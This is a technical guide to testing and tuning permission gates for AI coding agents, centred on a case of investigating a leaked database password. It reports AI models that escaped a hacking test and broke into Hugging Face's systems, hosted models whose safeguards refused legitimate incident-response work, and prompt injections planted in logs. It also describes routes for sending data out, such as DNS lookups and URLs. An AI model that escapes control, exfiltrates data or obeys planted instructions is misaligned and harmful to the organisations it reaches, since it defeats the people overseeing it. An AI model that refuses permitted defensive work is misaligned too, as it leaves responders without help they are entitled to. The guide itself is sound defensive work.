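A team can measure a new rule's errors before the rule interrupts anyone by having the gate record what it would have decided but let the call continue. For `guard-env.sh`, the developer makes a copy, changes `exit 2` to `exit 0` in the `refuse` line and gives the copy its own log file. The existing deny rules and hooks should stay on during the trial so that the files they cover remain protected.

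A week of trial logs will probably show the most common false blocks, but not how the agent would have responded to them. Once the team enforces the rule, the agent will retry some calls and replace others, so the number of blocks may differ from that in the trial. The team should keep counting blocks after enforcement begins.

### Labelling blocks and passes

Next, someone has to judge which recorded decisions were right. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, argues that false positives deserve the same depth of analysis as true positives. The first example has only about 57 blocks, so the team can review them all.

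The passes are harder to check because misses are rare among them. More than 9,900 passes include an average of 3.4 misses, so a random sample of 300 would contain an average of 0.1 misses. Finding none gives the team almost no information about the miss rate. Sampling more heavily where harm is likely works better, such as among reads outside the project or calls that send data somewhere. The team then has to weight the results. If it labels one in ten of the reads outside the project and finds two misses, it should estimate about 20 in that group. Files with fake secrets can provide further harmful cases, since the team knows in advance that the gate should block access to them.

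A user may override a correct block because they are in a hurry, don't know what the file contains or have stopped reading the prompts, so an override doesn't prove that the block was false. In Anthropic's experiment, testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw. OpenAI's reviewing model accepted 99.1% of the requests that users had approved, and the other 0.9% are false blocks only if the users were right to approve them.

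A block that nobody overrides may still be false, because the agent may have found a poor substitute for the blocked call. A block during a harmless task can also be correct. Tool-Guard, the other gate that Hashemi Rad and colleagues tested, blocked calls in 32 of the harmless conversations, and the task authorised none of those calls.

The person who labels a call should look at the file, the destination and the user's request, preferably without knowing what the gate decided. Calls that the gate delayed but later allowed belong in a separate category, because the delay slowed the work but didn't prevent it.

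### Testing on new paths

The patterns rewritten to fit sixteen files failed on all five files added afterwards. To catch such failures, a team should set aside some test paths before anyone writes the rules. These should preferably be whole projects, because files in one project tend to follow the same naming habits.

The test needs unfamiliar harmless files as well as unfamiliar secrets. Axelsson discusses a large evaluation of intrusion detectors in which the detection rate fell sharply on attacks the detectors hadn't seen before, while the false-alarm rate barely changed. Axelsson suspects this rate held steady only because the harmless traffic was the same kind as before.

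The paths also shouldn't come only from places where the gate is known to help. Reddy and colleagues measured a gain of 12.4 percentage points on all 50 airline tasks, but a gain of 30 points on eight tasks selected for the kind of error their gates prevent.

A test without errors doesn't prove that the error rate is zero. If a gate wrongly blocks 1% of harmless calls, the chance that it makes no mistake in 300 independent trials is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So a team that sees no errors in 300 trials can be about 95% confident that the rate is below 1%. As a rule of thumb, the 95% upper limit after a test without errors is three divided by the number of trials. To show with the same confidence that the false-block rate is below 0.4%, a team would need about 750 trials without an error.

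*Parallax* (2026), a paper on a security system for agents, reports that the default configuration blocked none of 50 legitimate actions, though the true false-block rate could still be as high as about 6%. The strictest configuration blocked 18 of the 50. A classifier caused 14 of those blocks, all of them on writing files, deleting files, sending email or making web requests.

Similar tool calls may not be independent trials. Reading 300 files in the same folder is closer to one trial than to 300, because a single rule probably decides them all. Hashemi Rad and colleagues built nine versions of each of 17 scenarios. The margin of error for one agent's failure rate was 7 to 8 percentage points when they treated all the versions as independent, but about 18 when they accounted for versions sharing a scenario.

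### Running known cases after every change

Each error the team finds should become a permanent test. The following script reads a list of paths, each with the exit code that `guard-env.sh` should return:

```bash
while read -r want path; do
  jq -n --arg p "$path" \
    '{tool_name: "Read", tool_input: {file_path: $p}}' |
    ./guard-env.sh 2>/dev/null
  got=$?
  [ "$got" = "$want" ] || echo "FAIL: $path gave $got, expected $want"
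done < cases.txt
```

The file `cases.txt` could start like this:

```text
2 /home/ana/shop/.env
2 /home/ana/shop/.env.staging
0 /home/ana/shop/.env.example
0 /home/ana/shop/src/config.env.ts
```

The script prints nothing if every result is as expected. The guard also logs the test calls, with a session field of `null`, so the team should leave them out when it counts real decisions. Once the author has used a held-out path to fix a rule, that path belongs in `cases.txt`, and the next held-out test needs a new path.

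The team should run these cases after every rule change and harness update. For a classifier gate, it should run each case several times, because the same call can get different answers. Cursor used repeated runs to find unstable decisions and tightened its classifier until it behaved more consistently.

Changing the agent's model calls for a new trial of the gates on complete tasks. Reddy and colleagues chose their gates using a small model. When they tried the same gates with a stronger model, its overall success rate rose, but it did worse on three tasks where a gate had blocked a call. The stronger model attempted different actions from the small one.

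After each trial, the team should calculate the rates separately for each type of task and record how many sessions each rate is based on. Some types will be too rare for a reliable rate. An ordinary month of logs may contain no investigation of a break-in, so a false-block rate of 0.4% for that month can't be used to predict how the gate would treat one.

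## Investigating an incident without letting secrets out

Suppose a team discovers that someone has logged in to its live database from an unknown address, and an agent helps find out how the password leaked. The agent needs to read 60 files, and the gate blocks 22 of them. All 60 reads should be allowed, so the false-block rate is 37%, compared with 0.4% in the ordinary month.

| Files | Number | What the investigation needs from them | Gate |
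|---|---|---|---|
| Server and database logs | 20 | The time and origin of each login | Allows |
| Source code and deployment scripts | 12 | Which programs load the password | Allows |
| Issues and exported chats | 6 | Places where someone may have pasted it | Allows |
| Credential files, such as `.env` | 9 | Which other keys were stored with it | Denies |
| Shell histories | 5 | Commands that contained it | Denies |
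| Agent transcripts and saved approvals | 4 | Further copies of it | Denies |
| Scripts the intruder left behind | 4 | What the intruder looked for and took | Denies |

The team denied access to most of these 22 files because they may contain secrets, and the investigation needs them for the same reason. To learn which keys the intruder could have taken, someone has to check which keys were in the files. A path rule can't allow an investigator to do this while blocking a thief, because both request the same file with the same tool. The path doesn't include the facts that distinguish them, such as an open case and a person responsible for it.

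The evidence can also mislead the agent. A web server's log records the URLs visitors request, so an intruder can put a prompt injection in it. The intruder's scripts may contain one too. An investigation needs both private data and untrusted content, so the team has to remove the agent's ways of sending data out.

### The Hugging Face investigation

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, faced a similar conflict in July 2026, after an AI agent broke into part of its production systems and obtained several credentials. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* reports that OpenAI later identified the attacker as its own models, which had escaped from a test of their hacking abilities.

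Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company used agents based on language models to analyse a log of the intruder's actions, which contained more than 17,000 events. The agents reconstructed the timeline, listed the credentials the intruder had touched and separated real damage from decoys. This took hours, when such work would usually take days.

The company first tried hosted models, which run on their providers' servers. The analysis required sending them large amounts of real attack commands and malicious code, and the providers' safeguards blocked those requests. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work".

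Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, which anyone can download and run on their own machines. According to Hugging Face, running it in-house also kept the attacker's data, and the credentials mentioned in that data, inside the company.

The safeguards that blocked Hugging Face were content checks at model providers, not path rules in a harness, so the case provides no error rate for a permission gate. It does show that judging a request by surface features can block legitimate work. Hugging Face writes that the safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". Exploit code looks the same whether an attacker or an investigator submits it, just as `.env` has the same name for both.

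Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), published on 27 July, describes the investigation in more detail. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) reproduces its summary. While stopping the intrusion, Hugging Face retrieved some of the attacker's logs from an outside machine and matched them with its own. It recovered about 17,600 actions over four and a half days. The attacker had encrypted much of its data, and GLM-5.2 helped the investigators decipher most of it.

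According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a plain search of the logs found only 25% of the secrets that investigators found after they reproduced the attacker's encryption and decoded the data. If a gate had kept the attack data from the analysis, Hugging Face might have left many of the stolen credentials in use.

Hugging Face hasn't said how many of its requests the hosted models refused, and nobody can tell from this case how many attackers the same safeguards stop. The company says its experience is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". But Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, quotes David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's adviser on AI, who said the safeguards had "actually impaired defensive security". Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Forlini that responders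 can't have tools that refuse to examine malicious code or get their account flagged during an active incident. His business depends on open models, so he has an interest in the argument, but the risk is real for any team that relies on a single hosted model.

### What providers offer verified defenders

Providers can reduce these refusals by checking who is asking. OpenAI was already doing so before the incident. Its *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (May 2026) describes a programme in which approved defenders get fewer refusals for work such as malware analysis. The safeguards still block credential theft and attacks on other people's systems.

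Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, revised in October 2026, has three levels of access. The lowest, Defense Access, covers incident response and malware analysis and is open to organisations and individuals. It applies to recent Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models, but Fable, one of the models Hugging Face tried, isn't listed.

Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access applications within two days, which is longer than Hugging Face's main analysis took. A team should therefore apply before it has an incident. On Enterprise and API accounts, an administrator also has to turn on access after approval. A security firm that investigates for clients needs separate approval for that work. Anthropic warns that even with access, the safeguards may block some permitted requests.

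Verified access also doesn't stop evidence from leaving the organisation. Anthropic normally requires participants to accept data retention so that it can monitor for misuse, although organisations with an existing exemption can avoid this for internal work. A provider may therefore let its hosted model analyse a stolen password file but also keep a copy of the file.

### Closing the provider exit and the network exit

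Data can leave an investigation in two main ways: to the provider of a hosted model, or over the network to any other address the agent or its programs can reach.

| Exit | What leaves through it | How to close it |
|---|---|---|
| The model's provider | The contents of every file the agent reads | Use a local model, or remove the secrets from the files first |
| The network | Whatever the agent or its programs send | Block all connections, including name lookups |

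Blocking unknown websites doesn't keep secrets from the model provider, because a hosted model has to receive the text to work on it. An attacker who controls the agent through a prompt injection can't normally read what the provider stores, so preventing leaks to unknown websites is usually more urgent. But secrets can reach the provider even if nobody attacks the agent.

The guidance from NVIDIA ranks egress control, a limit on the network destinations a process can reach, above most limits on reading. It makes three controls mandatory:

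- Block network connections except to known destinations.
- Block writes outside the workspace, the folder where the agent does its work.
- Block writes to configuration files, wherever they are.

NVIDIA only recommends preventing reads outside the workspace, ranking this below egress control. It bases the ranking on its security testers' experience and gives no measurements. The ranking still makes sense, because a read rule protects only the files its author thought of, while egress control also protects a password that someone pasted into `notes.txt`.

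An agent can read anything without leaking secrets if every route for sending data out is closed. In practice, it is hard to be sure that every route is closed, and several are easy to overlook.

Computers use the domain name system (DNS) to turn a name such as `shop.example` into a numerical address. SANS Internet Storm Center describes a flaw that the security company Check Point found in ChatGPT's sandbox for running code. The sandbox blocked ordinary web connections but allowed DNS lookups, which could carry data out. OpenAI deployed a fix in February 2026, and nobody found evidence of abuse. For ordinary work, NVIDIA recommends allowing lookups only through trusted servers, but an offline investigation doesn't need any lookups.

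Even a simple request to an approved website can carry data in its URL, as Vinay Thakker of KloudStax points out in Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents*. Many sites also let anyone publish on them, so approving one means trusting whoever publishes there as well as the company that runs it. According to noze, the Hugging Face attacker communicated entirely through public services, including datasets on Hugging Face itself. A list of reputable sites wouldn't have blocked that traffic.

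An agent that has read a database password can use it on any database it can reach. Blocking internet access doesn't prevent this if the agent can still reach the company's own network. An agent investigating an incident should therefore have no access to internal systems either, and should work from copies of their logs.

Someone has to take the agent's report of its findings out of the closed environment. If the report quotes a password, the password leaves with it, perhaps in an email to twenty people.

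An agent that can't send data out can still be misled by false evidence. An intruder could plant text in a log that blames an employee, and the agent might treat it as true. For every finding, the agent should cite the file and line it relied on, and a person should check the important findings against the original files.

Unrestricted reading is reasonable on a machine with no network, a local model and a person who reviews whatever leaves it, but not on a developer's laptop with a list of approved websites, because secrets can still leave the laptop in several ways.

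### Five ways to run the investigation

The table lists five ways to run the 60-file investigation. The first four use a hosted model and an ordinary internet connection. The agent reads each file once, and the prompts are only those for reading files.

| Arrangement | Files available | Prompts | Remaining exits | Damage to evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the denials | 38 | 0 | Provider and network, for the 38 files | The agent's commands may change logs or file dates |
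| Approve each file once | 60 | 22 | Provider and network, for all 60 files | The same |
| Suspend the rules | 60 | 0 | Provider and network, for every file the agent can reach | The same, and the agent may also edit protected files |
| Supply redacted copies | 60, of which 22 are incomplete | 0 | Provider and network, for the 38 files and any secrets the redaction missed | None to the originals, but the copies lack details |
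| Use a temporary offline environment with a local model | 60 | 0 | The report and anything else a person takes out | None to the originals |

**Keeping the denials** protects the 22 files but may leave the main question unanswered. The agent can see from the logs when the stranger logged in, but not that the password also appears in a shell history. In a small case like this, a person could read the 22 files and tell the agent only what it needs to know, but nobody could have read Hugging Face's 17,600 actions by hand in a few hours.

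**Approving each file once** makes all 60 files available. In Claude Code, the team would first have to replace the deny rules with ask rules, because an approval can't override a denial. That change may also lift the sandbox's limits on those files and let a shell command read them without a prompt.

The 22 prompts add little protection. The investigation needs these files, so the right answer is yes every time, and each approval sends another file to the provider. Prompts are more useful for detecting a request for a 61st file, which might come from an instruction planted in a log. The team could approve the 22 files as a list and have the gate prompt for anything else.

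**Suspending the rules** is the quickest option to set up and the most dangerous. It opens every protected file on the computer, even those unrelated to the case, while the agent is reading text that an intruder wrote. Somebody also has to remember to restore the rules. In Claude Code, the team would have to delete the deny rules from the settings, and forgetting to put them back would affect later sessions too.

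**Redacted copies** let the agent work on the structure of the files without the secrets in them. A program replaces each secret with a label and uses the same label wherever that secret occurs:

```text
.env.production   DB_PASSWORD=[secret 4]
.zsh_history      PGPASSWORD=[secret 4] psql -h db.shop.example
issue-212.txt     Config dump: DB_PASSWORD=[secret 4]
```

The agent can see that the live database's password also appears in a public issue, a likely source of the leak, without needing the password itself. The program should keep the list of labels and secrets outside the agent's reach. It should also redact secrets in the 38 files the gate allows, because `issue-212.txt` is one of them.

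A redaction program can only remove secrets it recognises. In the Hugging Face case, a plain search would have missed three of every four secrets the investigators eventually found. Redaction can also damage encrypted data so that nobody can decode it, which makes it a poor method for the intruder's four scripts. It suits material that has to leave the company, after the investigators know what to remove. The public replay accompanying Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* covers 17,613 actions, with live credentials and hostnames removed or replaced by generic ones.

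**A temporary offline environment** gives the agent complete copies of all 60 files without sending them to anyone. It takes the most preparation, because the team needs hardware that can run a capable model and has to install the model and the harness before disconnecting the machine. According to noze, Hugging Face used a quantised version of GLM-5.2, which stores the model's numbers less precisely so that it needs less memory. A smaller model would need even less memory, but it may miss connections between files. SANS Internet Storm Center recommends testing any such tool on real malicious files before an incident.

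The offline environment is the best of the five options for a team that has prepared it. A team without suitable hardware can give a hosted model redacted copies and have a person examine the intruder's scripts on an isolated machine. Both approaches leave the gate on the developers' computers unchanged.

### Opening and closing the exception

Even an offline environment is an exception to the team's usual rules, because it contains the files that those rules protect. It needs a named owner, a fixed list of files and an end. For the database case, the procedure could look like this:

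1. **Copy the evidence.** A person copies the 60 files to a new folder, preferably from a snapshot of the disk. Working on the original computer could add commands to the shell history or change the dates on files. The person then records a fingerprint of every copy.
2. **Replace the database password.** The intruder has it, so this shouldn't wait for the analysis. The copies from step 1 preserve the old settings.
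3. **Approve the exception.** Someone other than the investigator records the case number, the reason, the list of files, the people with access and the time at which access ends.
4. **Start the environment.** The agent can read the evidence but not change it, and it can write only to a separate folder for its findings.
5. **Log the work.** The log records each command with the case number and the investigator's name. It leaves out file contents, and the agent can't edit it.
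6. **Approve additions.** If the agent needs a 61st file, the investigator explains why, and the person from step 3 adds a copy to the evidence.
7. **End access on time.** A scheduled job outside the environment shuts it down after, say, eight hours. An extension needs a new approval.
8. **Check what leaves.** A person reads the report and searches it for every secret found in the evidence. They can search for the exact strings, which is more reliable than a general scan for text that looks like a password.
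9. **Close the case.** The team checks the fingerprints again, deletes the environment and stores the evidence and logs in encrypted form for as long as its lawyers or insurers require.

The fingerprints for step 1 take two commands:

```bash
cd /srv/case-17/evidence
find . -type f -print0 | sort -z | xargs -0 sha256sum > ../manifest.txt
```

Running `sha256sum --check --quiet ../manifest.txt` at the end, in the same folder, prints the name of any file that has changed. Someone who can edit both the evidence and the list could hide a change, so the team should keep a second copy of the list elsewhere.

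For step 4, a team that uses Docker could start the environment like this:

```bash
docker run --rm -it --network none --read-only --gpus all \
  --mount type=bind,src=/srv/case-17/evidence,dst=/evidence,readonly \
  --mount type=bind,src=/srv/case-17/findings,dst=/findings \
  --mount type=bind,src=/srv/models,dst=/models,readonly \
  --tmpfs /tmp \
  case-tools
```

The `case-tools` image is a prepared set of programs that includes the harness and the software that runs the model. Both have to be in the same container because `--network none` blocks connections to anything outside it. The two `readonly` entries stop the agent from changing the evidence or the model. The harness must work with a local model, and the image shouldn't contain any of the team's keys.

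A container uses the same operating-system kernel as the computer it runs on. NVIDIA recommends a virtual machine, which has its own kernel, for stronger separation. A virtual machine is worth the effort when the evidence includes an intruder's programs. In the Hugging Face attack, the intruder started in a single data-processing worker and gained control of the machine it ran on. The agent should read an intruder's programs without running them.

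The company may also have deny rules that its staff can't change. NVIDIA recommends such rules for critical files outside the workspace, and says not even a manual approval should override them. The procedure works under such rules because the agent reads copies in its own workspace, and the rules for the originals stay in force.

Thakker also asks how a team closing a case can know that an injected instruction is gone once the session has ended. A hijacked agent may have written it into its memory or a shared file, where it could affect the next session. In the offline environment, the agent can leave files only in the findings folder. The team should treat that folder as untrusted and keep other agents from reading it until a person has checked it.

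### Replacing the exposed keys

After an intrusion into its systems, Hugging Face revoked the affected credentials and then began replacing others as a precaution. The team in the example also needs to replace more than the database password, because the intruder may have looked where nine credential files were stored.

| Key | When to replace it |
|---|---|
| The password the intruder used | Right after copying the evidence |
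| Other keys in files the intruder could read | The same day, without waiting for signs of misuse |
| A key that creates other credentials | The same day, along with everything it has created |
| Keys that turn up during the analysis | As soon as the agent or a person finds them |
| Keys that a hosted model received during the investigation | Before the case closes |

A key that creates other credentials needs particular care. According to noze, the Hugging Face intruder found a signing key and used it to issue valid access tokens. Cancelling tokens one at a time won't keep the intruder out, because the intruder can make new ones until the company replaces the key.

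Replacing keys early also makes the investigation safer. If the team changes the database password before the agent reads the copied files, the password in those files no longer works. A redaction mistake or a route out that the team forgot to block then does much less harm, though it can still expose customer data and any key the team hasn't yet identified.

The new credentials have to go on clean machines, because an intruder who still controls a server can read any new credential as soon as it is stored there. Hugging Face rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the credentials.

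Short-lived credentials would reduce this work next time, because a stolen one soon stops working. Thakker warns that a refresh token, which a program uses to get new credentials, counts as a long-lived secret if it is stored next to them.

After each replacement, someone should try the old key from a safe machine. Many services allow several valid keys at once, so creating a new one doesn't necessarily cancel the one the intruder has.
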